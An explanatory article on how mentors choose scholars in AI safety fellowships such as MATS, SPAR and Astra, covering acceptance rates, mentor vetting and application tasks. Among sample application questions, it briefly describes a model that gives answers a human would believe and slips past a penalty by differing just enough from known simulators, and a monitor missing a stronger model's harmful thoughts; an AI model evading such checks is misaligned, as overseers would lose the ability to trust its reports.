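# How mentors choose their own scholars in AI safety fellowships

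## What is a multi-mentor fellowship, and who decides who gets in?

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term program in which newcomers to the field carry out a research project under an experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and the projects range from machine learning experiments and mathematical theory to policy and computer security. A multi-mentor fellowship brings together dozens of these experienced researchers, called mentors. The program provides money, administration and, if it meets in person, office space and sometimes housing. The mentors, most of whom work at AI companies, research nonprofits, government institutes or universities, provide the projects and supervision. They also do much of the selection, and people usually get in because a particular mentor wants to work with them.

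MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is the best documented of these programs. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) and Astra, which the Berkeley research center Constellation runs, work similarly. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a December 2026 survey by an applicant, compares the public project lists of MATS and SPAR with those of two other programs, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp.

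The programs use different words for the same things. A *mentor* is a researcher who supervises people in the program and has the main say in choosing them. A *scholar* is someone a program has admitted to do research under a mentor; MATS now prefers "fellow", and SPAR uses "mentee". A *stream* is one mentor, or a small group of mentors, with a shared research agenda and its own places for scholars. A *track* is a broad research area, such as empirical work or policy, that contains several streams. Constellation calls Astra's two broad areas "streams", but they are tracks in this sense. SPAR lists projects instead of streams, and a project with its mentor amounts to a small stream.

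MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares applying to the program's streams with applying to PhD supervisors. As in many doctoral programs, an applicant needs a particular researcher to accept them, and the institution's general approval is of little use without that.

### Three programs

MATS is a nonprofit that runs full-time cohorts in Berkeley and London. It planned its largest program to date for June through August 2026, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors. At that ratio, a typical mentor chooses one or two scholars, often together with colleagues. Before that summer, MATS counted 446 scholars over four years.

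In 2026 MATS also moved to three cohorts a year. The first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, and had seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, system security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The winter cohort runs for twelve weeks from January 19, 2027. MATS pays winter scholars $1,600 a week ($19,200 in total) and covers travel, housing, office space, and weekday lunches and dinners. Scholars can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Afterwards they can apply, with their mentor's endorsement, for a funded extension of six or twelve months. About 80% of applicants have received one in recent cohorts. Applications for the summer 2027 cohort, scheduled for June 1 to August 20, open on December 17.

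SPAR is part-time and remote. Its spring 2026 round ran from February 16 to May 16 with more than 130 projects, which SPAR described as the most of any AI safety research fellowship up to then. The fall 2025 round had a little over 80 projects, and SPAR expected to accept more than 200 scholars for them. Most projects require 5 to 20 hours a week from scholars, and SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10. SPAR doesn't have to provide housing or an office, though a project can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research costs. This makes SPAR much cheaper to expand than a residential program, which partly explains how it can be the larger of the two with part-time mentors.

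Astra is full-time and takes place mainly at Constellation's center in Berkeley, where many AI safety organizations work. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page describes a five-month program with a stipend of $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month in computing for each scholar doing empirical research. The current cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation announced more than 25 mentors for its strategy and governance side alone, but its calls for applications don't give the number of scholars. The only firm figure is for the first cohort, in early 2024, for which Constellation planned on around 20 people.

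### How many people get in

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 15% of 429 applicants. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of everyone who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The two rates differ because some people drop out of the long application process without being rejected. For summer 2026, the comparable rate is roughly 5.5%, based on about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers.

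These rates measure how many people compete for each place, but they alone don't show that newer scholars are better than earlier ones, because a program with a growing reputation also attracts more applicants who have learned what reviewers look for.

An overall acceptance rate also hides how unevenly applications are spread across projects. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in fall 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% found a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR sensibly offers these figures as a reason to apply widely, but the gain is smaller than it would be if every application were an independent draw with the same odds. In that case, a 13% success rate from one or two applications would imply about 50%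 from six to ten. The shortfall suggests that mentors agree to some extent about whom to turn down, or that people's sixth and seventh applications are weaker than their first. People who apply to many projects may also differ from those who apply to one.

### An unsigned analysis of MATS applications

The summer 2026 figures for MATS come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a web analysis dated May 10, 2026. It is the most detailed public account of how any of these programs selects people, though its origins call for some caution. It covers cohorts 6 to 10, the last of which is summer 2026. Its 31 analyses draw on application records, mentors' evaluations of their scholars, alumni publications and an alumni survey, and the author removed personal details before running them.

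The page names no author, though it is written in the first person and makes recommendations. The author probably worked for or with MATS, since hardly anyone outside the organization could have assembled those records. A remark that one data problem had been "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI coding agent did some of the work. According to the introduction, the motive for the analysis was the design of selection for autumn 2026, and a list of proposed changes for that cohort follows the findings. MATS's FAQ and its pages for the summer and autumn 2026 cohorts neither mention the analysis nor confirm its figures.

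Parts of it agree with what MATS has published. For example, the 120 offers match the 120 places that MATS announced. But the author writes in May that the summer program had just started, while MATS gives June as the start. The figures look like real internal data in an unreviewed working document. The author made no overall correction for running many statistical tests, so some of the findings are likely to be flukes. The author rightly puts the most weight on patterns that recur across cohorts, because a result from one cohort or a handful of streams deserves much less trust.

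### Four ways of dividing the decision

**At SPAR, each mentor reviews everyone who applies to them.** Mentors control the whole selection process, from the application questions to the final choice, and can take nobody if they find no good match. SPAR's staff advertise the projects, handle the paperwork and advise mentors on managing applications, but they do not decide whom to shortlist. Someone who applies to five projects gets five separate reviews, each by a mentor with different criteria. At MATS, each stream similarly reviewed its own applicants until the program introduced some central review for cohort 9.

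**Mentors choose from a pool that the program has already screened.** In central screening, program staff or their tools review applications against common criteria before mentors see them. *MATS fellow selection* identifies summer 2026 as the first MATS cohort with a centralized review, after which the streams ranked the remaining applicants. For winter 2027, applicants first apply to tracks, and those who advance can then apply to any number of streams within them. Astra's strategy and governance track follows the same order. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* page lists an initial screening, then mentor-specific screening, which may involve a work test or a request for writing samples, and finally an interview. A mentor can still reject anyone in the pool, but the program may have already screened out someone the mentor would have accepted.

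In a multi-mentor fellowship, several mentors share one application, and getting in is separate from finding a mentor. The largest example is a group of empirical researchers at MATS, called "megastream" in summer 2026 and "Anthropic Stream" in the autumn. In the summer version, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitched projects at the start of the program. Scholars had about a week to try some out and submit their preferences. From the second week, each scholar had a project, and the researcher who had proposed it became their primary mentor. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group with its own MATS stream, also pairs each scholar with whichever of its mentors suits that scholar best.

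Astra's empirical track is closer to this arrangement than to the one Astra's other track uses. Applicants go through a screening, a coding test, a reference check, work tests and an interview. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* page, scholars are paired with mentors only at the start of the program, when their host organization pitches projects to them. Constellation does not specify who makes the final admission decision, so it is unclear how much say an individual mentor has in it.

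Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), selects MATS scholars through his own research sprint, which runs in parallel with the main admissions process. The sprint can also lead to a place with another MATS mentor, Arthur Conmy, who announced that for summer 2026 he would also interview people from it whom Nanda could not take.

So one program can contain several of these arrangements at once. In summer 2026, two MATS applicants might have gone through quite different procedures, and someone comparing their results would need to know which one each went through.

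### How this differs from a committee

The usual alternative is for a committee to admit people to a cohort and arrange supervision later, if at all. MATS also runs a program this way, called the Residency. Its staff review the applications, with input from advisors where appropriate, and invite a shortlist to a paid work test or a panel interview. Astra has a similar option within its strategy and governance track. Experienced professionals can be considered for an "independent" route, where Constellation's own team supports them instead of a mentor.

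A committee can rank all of its applicants and fill a set number of places from the top of the list. When mentors choose, there is no such list. A strong applicant can be rejected because the two mentors in the right area each had one place and preferred somebody else, while a less accomplished applicant gets in by having exactly the skill that a less popular project needs. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors look for specific skills and that the next round will have different mentors. Rejection by one mentor is weaker evidence than rejection by a committee of how an applicant compares with the field, and mostly suggests that the mentor found someone more suitable.

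Program staff still have a good deal of power because they decide who gets to be a mentor. SPAR generally wants mentors to have at least the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS scholar, and it vets the projects they propose. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. An applicant who fits none of the chosen mentors has nobody to apply to, even with a strong application.

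## Why do programs let mentors choose?

MATS has explained its reasons most fully of the three programs, and the core of its argument dates from 2022, when the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the program. Kidd, Warlop and Z (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, described a "mentor-centered" program that would be very flexible about what mentors wanted and would let them leave at any time. They asked each mentor for a set of questions good enough to identify people the mentor would be happy to supervise.

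### MATS's argument

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives a longer explanation. For that program, which had 63 scholars and 23 mentors, MATS chose mentors first and then admitted scholars to the mentors' specifications. It did so mainly because it considered mentors the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. It also needed a list of mentors before it could settle the number of scholars, because funding depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors.

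Mentors are plausibly the best judges of who will do well on their own projects. A researcher planning a set of experiments knows which skills the work needs, and which gaps in a newcomer's knowledge a weekly meeting can fill. Program staff would have to guess at this for dozens of agendas. That doesn't necessarily make mentors the best judges of who will do the most for AI safety over a career, and much of the later criticism is about the difference between these two judgments.

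Mentors also make mistakes about their own projects. In winter 2023–24, MATS paid an outside company, CodeSignal, to test some applicants' general programming ability. One mentor turned down an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect score, and later told MATS in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience. Another mentor, who knew at least one applicant personally, scored everyone on a spreadsheet to guard against favoritism and found that this took a lot of time and didn't help much.

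The other part of the argument is that mentors' time is scarce. Kidd and colleagues called it the program's limiting constraint in 2022 and concluded, "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." Rocket and colleagues repeated that sentence and added results from a survey of mentors. Of those who responded, 74% said mentoring took time away from the same projects they worked on outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of that time on projects they couldn't fit in alongside MATS. 95% said that spending time on one more scholar would have meant less progress on their own work. The program had 23 mentors, so 74% is at most 17 people.

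These figures show that mentoring is a burden, but not that mentors found it too heavy. The mentors in that program wanted more scholars than MATS could fund. Far fewer of them found that the program had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this to first-time mentors hoping for too much from ten weeks. A mentor who gets little research out of the program has even more reason to care which scholars take part.

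Rocket and colleagues also believe that a few scholars will account for most of the program's impact. They use this to justify difficult application tasks, which help mentors tell the best applicants from the good ones, even if the tasks discourage some promising people from applying.

The long tail is a good reason to test applicants carefully, but not to lean towards rejecting them. If a few people do account for most of the impact, missing one of them is the worst mistake a mentor can make in selection. Suppose ten good applicants compete for one place, and nine of them would each do research worth 1 unit while the tenth would do research worth 20. A mentor who turns down one of the nine and takes another loses nothing. A mentor who takes a weak applicant instead of one of the nine loses at most 1 unit, plus some wasted hours. A mentor who takes one of the nine instead of the tenth loses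 19 units.

A better reason for preferring rejection is that good applicants outnumber the places, so someone nearly as good usually takes the rejected applicant's place. Rocket and colleagues describe the applicants just below the line as generally quite talented. Ryan Kidd, who has led MATS's strategy since 2022, has written that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options. Rejecting them hurts the field as well as the applicants, but with a fixed number of places, more lenient mentors would only have rejected different people. The preference for rejection does the most damage when a mentor leaves a place empty instead of taking a chance on someone.

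### The chain of trust

If mentors choose the scholars, the choice of mentors matters a lot. MATS's executives chose the mentors for winter 2023–24 themselves. They considered how much each candidate's research agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of it, how much experience the candidate had, and what the candidate would do without MATS's support. They also looked at the mentors as a group, since a second mentor on the same topic may add less than the first. Rocket and colleagues announced that future programs would have an advisory board.

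MATS staff don't have to be experts in every branch of AI safety, because they delegate much of the selection. *MATS mentor selection*, a post written mainly by Daniel Filan, describes this as a "chain of trust": staff choose advisors, advisors help choose mentors, mentors choose scholars, and scholars often choose their own projects. MATS keeps some oversight at every stage. For winter 2024–25, it used this process to decide among 87 mentor applicants, who together expected to take 223 scholars. MATS planned to accept 80 scholars.

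Staff listed about 100 possible advisors, cut the list to about 30, and invited all of those. Twelve were available. They came from research nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Six worked on AI control (preventing AI systems from causing harm even if they are untrustworthy) or on attacking systems to find their weaknesses, and six worked on interpretability. Only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents.

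The advisors mostly rated people whose field they knew. They gave each applicant an overall score from 1 to 10 and listed the minimum and ideal number of scholars for that person. They also recorded how confident they were and whether they had a conflict of interest. Each applicant got ratings from at least three advisors, except one who had applied late.

Staff then made the decisions, mainly from the average scores. They generally accepted everyone who scored 7 or above. They also took some applicants who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because they suspected that their sample of advisors was biased. They paid special attention to advisors who specialized in neglected areas, and made room for one very prominent researcher who came forward after they had expected to finish.

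| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Share accepted | Scholar places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Interpretability researchers were the largest group of applicants and the least successful. This was in line with MATS's plans, as Rocket and colleagues had written that mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, took up too much of the winter 2023–24 program and that they would reduce its share. MATS can change what its scholars work on in this way without overruling any mentor's choice of scholar.

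Both mentor selection and applicant screening have changed since then. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd put the mentor selection committee at 20 to 40 people. Mentors no longer see every application because applications are screened centrally.

MATS's account of the chain of trust described the advisors' fields and employers but did not name them. A commenter objected that such statistics gave outsiders almost nothing to judge by, and that names would be better because they would create "concrete points of accountability". MATS replied that it had promised not to name the advisors without their consent, so that they could rate people honestly without fear of reprisals, as in anonymous peer review. The commenter answered that most peer review in the history of science was not anonymous, and suggested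 letting advisors opt in to being named.

MATS later did much the same and named ten of the twelve advisors. The other two had asked not to be named. At least two of the ten, Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, had been MATS mentors the previous winter. Existing mentors therefore help decide who else can mentor, although MATS disregarded any ratings that advisors gave themselves. The ratings are still private, so outsiders can't see what kinds of research the advisors favored.

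### How places limit a mentor's choice

Before mentors read any applications, MATS also decides how many scholars each can have. In winter 2023–24, its executives gave each place to the mentor for whom one more scholar seemed most valuable, up to the limit that mentor had set. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any, but a new mentor could also get a first scholar before an experienced one got an eighth.

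In winter 2024–25, the advisors' scores and recommended numbers largely determined how many scholars MATS offered each mentor. For returning mentors, MATS also used ratings from their former scholars and from its research managers, the staff who support projects from week to week. The 80 places covered only 36% of the total that prospective mentors had requested. When some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS had offered them, staff gave the places to other mentors and to people on the waiting list. The final number of scholars was 77.

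Interpretability mentors had about 2.6 places each on average, while governance mentors had 1.3. The number of places affects whom a mentor can accept. A mentor with four places can take three safe choices and one unusual applicant, or pick two people whose skills complement each other, while a mentor with one has to decide whether to give it to the unusual applicant. With barely more places than mentors in summer 2026, many mentors now face that choice unless they select scholars together.

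### Is mentors' time still the bottleneck?

Money, not mentors' time, limited the size of the winter 2023–24 program. MATS had cut the scholars' stipend from $40 an hour to $30, and Rocket and colleagues estimate that this made room for about 18 more scholars. MATS also had no shortage of people willing to mentor. It received 87 mentor applications for winter 2024–25 and 115 for summer 2025. Kidd estimated in the January 2026 interview that applications from mentors were growing by about 50% a year, roughly as fast as applications from prospective scholars.

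MATS considers good supervisors scarce. A program can turn away most of the people who volunteer to mentor, as MATS does, and still have too few who supervise well. Whether MATS has too few depends on how accurate its advisors' ratings are, and it has published nothing that would let an outsider check their accuracy.

There is better evidence for a shortage in the field as a whole. At the end of 2025 MATS, now called MATS Research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what kinds of people AI safety organizations needed. A major bottleneck for technical organizations was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Even organizations with money to spend were hiring only people who needed little supervision. The exceptions were some larger organizations that had the capacity to take on more people but were prevented by internal limits on headcount. Kidd described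 the same problem in the interview, saying that employers want to know whether a new person is good enough to justify the extra management.

These were impressions from a small number of conversations, mostly about permanent jobs rather than three-month fellowships. MATS also has an interest in the result, because a shortage of supervision is a good reason to fund it. Still, the interviewees were doing the hiring and had little reason to invent the problem. The 2022 claim about mentors' time is reasonably well supported for the field, although money and the choice of mentors have had more effect on the size of MATS's cohorts.

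### Rotations as an alternative

An early objection was that the process was risky for applicants. In the 2022 program, people who passed a mentor's selection questions spent four weeks reading part-time and then two weeks on a trial project with the mentor. They went on to the eight-week program in Berkeley only if the trial went well. In May 2022 the commenter electroswing wrote that cautious people might not apply on these terms, since losing a summer opportunity at that stage would be a serious setback for a driven undergraduate.

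The commenter compared MATS to PhD programs that admit each student to one lab, and recommended copying the PhD programs that admit a strong cohort first. Scholars would rotate through two or three shorter trials with different mentors, and would leave the program only if all those mentors turned them down. Alternatively, MATS could promise unmatched people other paid work, such as writing summaries of AI safety research.

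The commenter thought the existing format would be fine if more than 90% of people got through the trial, hardly anyone suited more than one project, and a two-week trial was much more informative than a one-week trial. The organizers did not answer in the thread, but MATS's later experience is relevant to the first two conditions. By winter 2023–24, only Nanda's stream still had a trial stage of this kind, and 10 of its 30 trainees went on to the main program. On the second condition, one mentor that winter believed that at least one of their scholars had also had an offer from another mentor. So the objection was sound for the stream that kept the trial, but MATS had removed the risk for most scholars by dropping the trial elsewhere. An unsuccessful trial may also be useful to some people. Jay Bailey, who didn't get past Nanda's training in an earlier cohort, wrote that it had helped him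 decide whether to stay in interpretability.

Rotations take a lot of mentors' time. If each of the 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 had tried three mentors, the 23 mentors would have supervised 189 short placements, or about eight each. Rotations are more practical where many mentors do similar work and share the supervision. MATS's megastream, with its week of trying out projects, came close to this arrangement in summer 2026.

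### Mentors' interests and the field's needs

The best person for a mentor's project may not be the person the field most needs. In the comments on the winter 2023–24 retrospective, Akash, who works in AI policy, argued that MATS could not treat its scholars' interests as a given, because it had chosen both the mentors and the scholars. He thought MATS had too much interpretability and too little governance. Kidd replied that governance mentors were hard to find. MATS had approached seven people for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It approached 25 more researchers before summer 2024, and had four governance mentors for that program.

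Recruitment is only part of the explanation. Kidd said in the January 2026 interview that the selection committee had historically rated governance researchers relatively low, even though it included many governance researchers. He suspected that good governance research was harder to do.

The dispute sharpened in 2025, when Kidd (2025) argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organizations. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum where the post appeared, replied that MATS itself was selecting for the wrong things. When Kidd pointed out that mentors' ratings of their scholars had gone up, Habryka answered that more of the mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill, and that MATS had become good at finding people who had it. He argued that if MATS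 serves as a hiring pipeline for large, fast-growing organizations, it will come under pressure to supply the people they need to carry out research rather than people who could lead. He added that most of the mentors whose research he admired didn't necessarily know what was most important for the field.

Kidd largely accepted the description. He wrote that more and more mentors cared mainly about research ability rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy. He saw this as "a feature, not a bug", and said that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly felt the same way and thought people could learn strategy on the job. Habryka agreed that they often could, but he worried about recruiting people who didn't seem to care much about the danger from AI.

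MATS gave figures relevant to that worry in the discussion of the winter 2023–24 retrospective. Mentors rated how strongly reducing AI risk motivated each scholar. Of the scholars who scored 5 out of 10 or lower, 63% worked with mentors at the big AI companies, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. Mentors at these companies may attract or choose less committed people, or they may be stricter judges. MATS thought both were probably true, but the figures can't separate the two explanations because each mentor rated only their own scholars.

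MATS's own interviews from late 2025 partly support Habryka. Employers mostly wanted what MATS calls "Iterators", researchers who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. But MATS suggests that people who set new agendas, whom it calls "Connectors", may be worth more to the field. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the day-to-day work. MATS has not formally checked how well its similar report from 2024 held up, so this forecast has no track record. If it is right, though, mentors who choose the best person for this summer's experiments may be choosing skills that will soon lose much of their value.

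Kidd has conceded a narrower version of the point. He told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS's selection gives little weight to broad knowledge of AI safety, mostly because mentors don't necessarily want it, and that this is "maybe a weakness" if the program doesn't help people acquire it. MATS offers seminars and occasional workshops for that purpose, but in the 2025 thread he acknowledged that its strategy workshops and reading groups had drawn little interest compared with the seminars.

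Letting mentors choose can also protect unusual tastes. One mentor in the thread deliberately chose scholars who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking, without much pressure to produce anything visible. An admissions committee with a standard scoring sheet would probably not have picked the same people. But this freedom helps unconventional applicants only if the program has chosen some unconventional mentors. An applicant with no PhD or technical background replied that mentors like this one were incredibly hard to find, and that most seemed to want help testing a very specific hypothesis.

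A commenter named Jeremy accused MATS of failing at this, writing that it had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd answered that the complaint referred to two mentors, one of whom had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar. He called it a tough decision, which MATS had based partly on the selection committee's views and feedback from past scholars. Jeremy confirmed that he had meant those two, said he didn't know the details, and described his comment as low-effort criticism, so it is weak evidence about the two decisions.

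Jeremy did not think MATS could avoid responsibility by deferring to a committee of experts. Kidd had said that MATS deferred to one a lot, and admitted that choosing its members "necessarily entails some bias". He listed MATS's precautions to another critic: a committee that includes divergent thinkers, some mentors picked for diversity, and conflict-of-interest rules that cover colleagues, romantic partners and frequent collaborators. Jeremy thought that most of the alignment field had its priorities wrong, and that a panel of its respected members would therefore get them wrong too. But he gave Kidd and his colleagues credit for being willing to defend their research priorities directly.

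## What do mentors ask applicants to do?

In the first MATS cohorts, applying mostly meant writing essays in answer to mentors' selection questions. Applicants had to answer a separate set of questions for each mentor they applied to. Six mentors had signed up when applications opened for the summer 2022 program, and 17 when they opened for the winter one. MATS warned that some of the questions could be quite hard, and advised that one strong application might be worth more than moderate applications to several streams.

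### Some of the questions

A few early question sets are still available because applicants posted their answers. *My SERI MATS application*, by someone who got into the program in 2022, contains questions from three mentors.

Alex Gray's application questions were about language models. Applicants had to pick a risk that might arise in future systems and explain why it could matter a great deal. They then had to show how to produce the same failure in a model of the time, such as GPT-2, design a benchmark for tracking progress on it, say what data they would generate with $10,000, and suggest a technique to improve the benchmark score. Each answer depends on the one before, so an applicant who picks a risk that nobody can measure will struggle to design the benchmark. One applicant, who wrote a post about their answers, began with the risk that a monitoring model would miss harmful thoughts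 in a more powerful model. They ended up with a benchmark for paraphrasing sentences and admitted that progress on it wouldn't solve the original problem. Empirical safety researchers often face this difficulty, and a mentor can learn a good deal from how an applicant handles it.

Leo Gao asked applicants about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows. A model trained to answer questions about a camera feed might instead become a "human simulator", which gives whatever answer a person watching the feed would believe. Gao asked applicants to explain why penalizing models that resemble human simulators doesn't solve this. One applicant replied, among other things, that a model could predict what the known simulators would say and differ from them just enough to avoid the penalty. Gao's questions referred to two specific pieces of writing, and anyone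 who hadn't studied them would have struggled. He could have learned from the answers who already understood his subject, but very little about who could run an experiment.

Stuart Armstrong set a more mathematical problem about several classifiers that can already tell labeled pictures of huskies from labeled pictures of lions. Applicants had about 500 words to define when a new classifier is "independent" of the others, meaning that it uses different features, without being given a list of features. They had about 500 more to turn the definition into something a neural network could be trained on. Armstrong told them there might not be a standard solution. The problem tests whether applicants can make a vague idea precise and then make it usable.

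The applicant wrote all of this in a single pass and later added footnotes. In one, the applicant called an argument a stretch and blamed the deadline. In another, the applicant admitted to having thought a claim about how hard it is to compare two neural networks was established, when it was apparently still unproven. The applicant got in anyway, so at least one mentor was willing to overlook mistakes like these.

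For winter 2022, Dan Hendrycks asked applicants to summarize two posts from *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series he had co-written, and offered bonus points for substantive discussion or disagreement. He also asked for a 250- to 500-word critique of some prominent work in alignment theory. In answers posted as *SERI MATS*, one applicant objected that the series relied on a single authority for its claim about the importance of safety culture, and criticized an influential 2019 paper on learned optimization for leaving out language models. A mentor learns from this kind of task whether someone will tell a future supervisor that an argument is weak, which is hard to learn from a coding test.

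Other mentors' questions were only a sentence or two long. Rocket and colleagues quote one from winter 2023–24, in which David Dalrymple asked applicants for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system (a mathematical model that combines gradual change, sudden jumps and chance) and why they preferred it. Hardly anyone who hasn't worked with such systems has a favorite definition, so he could probably identify the specialists quickly. Jessica Rumbelow asked a question that more people could answer: what could someone learn about a model's training data by sending it unlimited inputs and reading the outputs, and how would the answer change if they also had access to its gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output?

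Having so many separate question sets sometimes caused problems. In winter 2022, Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar required applicants to attempt either a group of three problems or a single problem that began "Solve alignment given these relaxations". A formatting error scrambled the numbering, and a reader asked in the comments which problems were mandatory. A year later, applicants saw a mentor's questions only after selecting that mentor, and MATS had to warn them that the application was longer than it looked.

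### One applicant's 31 hours

By summer 2024, MATS had 40 mentors and released their questions in three waves. According to one applicant's detailed record, the process began with a short form and a résumé, and the first mentors' questions followed some weeks later. Only 10 of the 18 mentors in the first wave had set any. These mentors asked for anything from a few sentences to several hundred words. Some asked about experience in machine learning or research, and others wanted proposals for following up earlier papers, answers to conceptual problems in alignment, or an experiment in a Colab notebook (a web page for writing and running code).

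The applicant answered questions for 13 mentors, three of whom offered an interview. The applicant received nine more interview invitations from other mentors, including one whose questions they hadn't had time to answer. That mentor later made them an offer. The applicant concluded that the written answers mattered less than expected, and that some of the questions may have been effectively optional.

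A few mentors also sent follow-up questions or asked for a coding test, for which the applicant could reuse a score from an earlier job application. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, though one took 75. Mentors mainly wanted to hear the applicant's ideas about a question they were planning to research, and they pressed for details when the ideas were vague. They also asked about career plans, practical arrangements and, less often, technical points in machine learning. No mentor asked the applicant to describe overcoming a challenge or to recite a formula. Some mentors asked nothing and only offered to answer questions.

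The applicant prepared by studying each mentor's papers, but later decided it would have been better to practice coming up with research ideas. Some mentors' current interests had nothing to do with their published work.

| Part of the process | Hours |
|---|---|
| First answers to mentors' questions, across all three waves | 6–7 |
| Follow-up questions from three mentors, and interview preparation | 9 |
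| Nine interviews in one week, with preparation | 12 |
| Two later interviews, with preparation | 3 |

The total was about 31 hours. The first answers took about half an hour per mentor, and most of the remaining time went to mentors who were already interested. This is a fairly sensible use of an applicant's time, because the longest stages come when the chance of an offer is highest. But that chance could still be low at the interview stage. One mentor told the applicant that they were interviewing nine people out of 200 for a single place.

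This applicant was unusually successful, with five offers, so their experience probably doesn't generalize well. The interviewers were most interested in two items on the résumé: a benchmark for "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and work at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Mentors who already wanted to meet this person had little need for the written answers, but someone with a thinner résumé may have nothing else to show them. A year later, MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* told applicants that each mentor would judge them mainly on what they submitted to that mentor's stream, but could also see what they had written for other streams. If mentors could already see those answers in 2024, that may be how the applicant got an offer from a mentor whose questions they had skipped.

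After several months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety in 2026, Garg described applying as mainly reading mentors' pages, project after project. Applicants have to do this reading before they choose whom to apply to, and most of it doesn't lead to an offer.

### Neel Nanda's research task

Nanda has moved furthest from the short-answer format. In 2024 he said his stream relied heavily on a work task and had no interviews. He has refined the process over several years and, according to MATS's page *Neel Nanda*, has worked with about 60 MATS scholars.

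For the cohort that started in January 2026, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, trying to make progress on a mechanistic interpretability problem. They chose the problem themselves and could use his long list of suggestions. They then sent him a write-up and an executive summary, for which they could take up to two extra hours. General study beforehand didn't count towards the limit, so a beginner could spend weeks catching up first. People could also submit work they had already done, but he held it to a higher standard. Two years earlier, he had asked for about 10 hours of work, with a maximum of 16.

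He most wants an application to teach him something new. Ideally, the applicant picks a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. He wants people to be skeptical of their own findings and to try the obvious method before an elaborate one. For example, he warns that it is easy to waste effort on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features, when something simpler would work as well or better. He also looks for good choices about what to investigate, which are hard to assess when every applicant answers the same question.

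About 32 people then enter a five-week online exploration phase, with a stipend. They spend the first three weeks preparing part-time, with reading, talks and small projects of a few days each. In the last two weeks, they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. The eight or so with the best sprint projects go on to twelve weeks in person, during which each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

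Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gives the same numbers for the summer 2026 round: about 32 people in the exploration phase, from February 2 to March 6, and about eight in the research phase, from June 1. Applications closed on December 23, 2025, and first decisions were due around January 12. MATS's general application stayed open until January 18 and took only one or two hours, according to *Applying to MATS*. Someone who failed Nanda's first stage therefore still had a few days to apply elsewhere in MATS, which made a long task less risky. For summer 2025, his applications also closed before the others opened, according to *Apply to MATS 8.0*.

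The chance of getting from the trial phase to the main program has fallen. In the round before winter 2023–24, nine of the 19 people who completed the trial went on. That winter it was 10 of 30, and by 2026 it was about one in four. Nanda now sees more people at work for each place, which should help him choose, but more of them spend five weeks on the trial without getting a place. The stipend makes this easier for them, but in winter 2023–24 the money ran short, and 24 trainees received $4,800 each while 15 took part unpaid.

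Nanda's main argument for this effort is that it lets him find the most promising people instead of those who look best on paper. His scholars' backgrounds partly support this. Of the 33 scholars he listed from four recent cohorts, 13 were machine learning graduate students, recent PhDs or postdocs. The other 20 included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and a former entrepreneur. Five of his eight scholars in summer 2025 had started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. A mentor who sorted applicants by publications would probably have missed several of these people. But Nanda describes his assessments as "still super noisy".

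The sprint gives him roughly 80 hours of each person's work to judge, many times more than any interview could. But because two people produce each project, a strong researcher with a poor partner may do badly, and a weaker one with a very good partner may get through. Scholars will also work in pairs during the main program, though, so a mentor has reason to care how well they collaborate.

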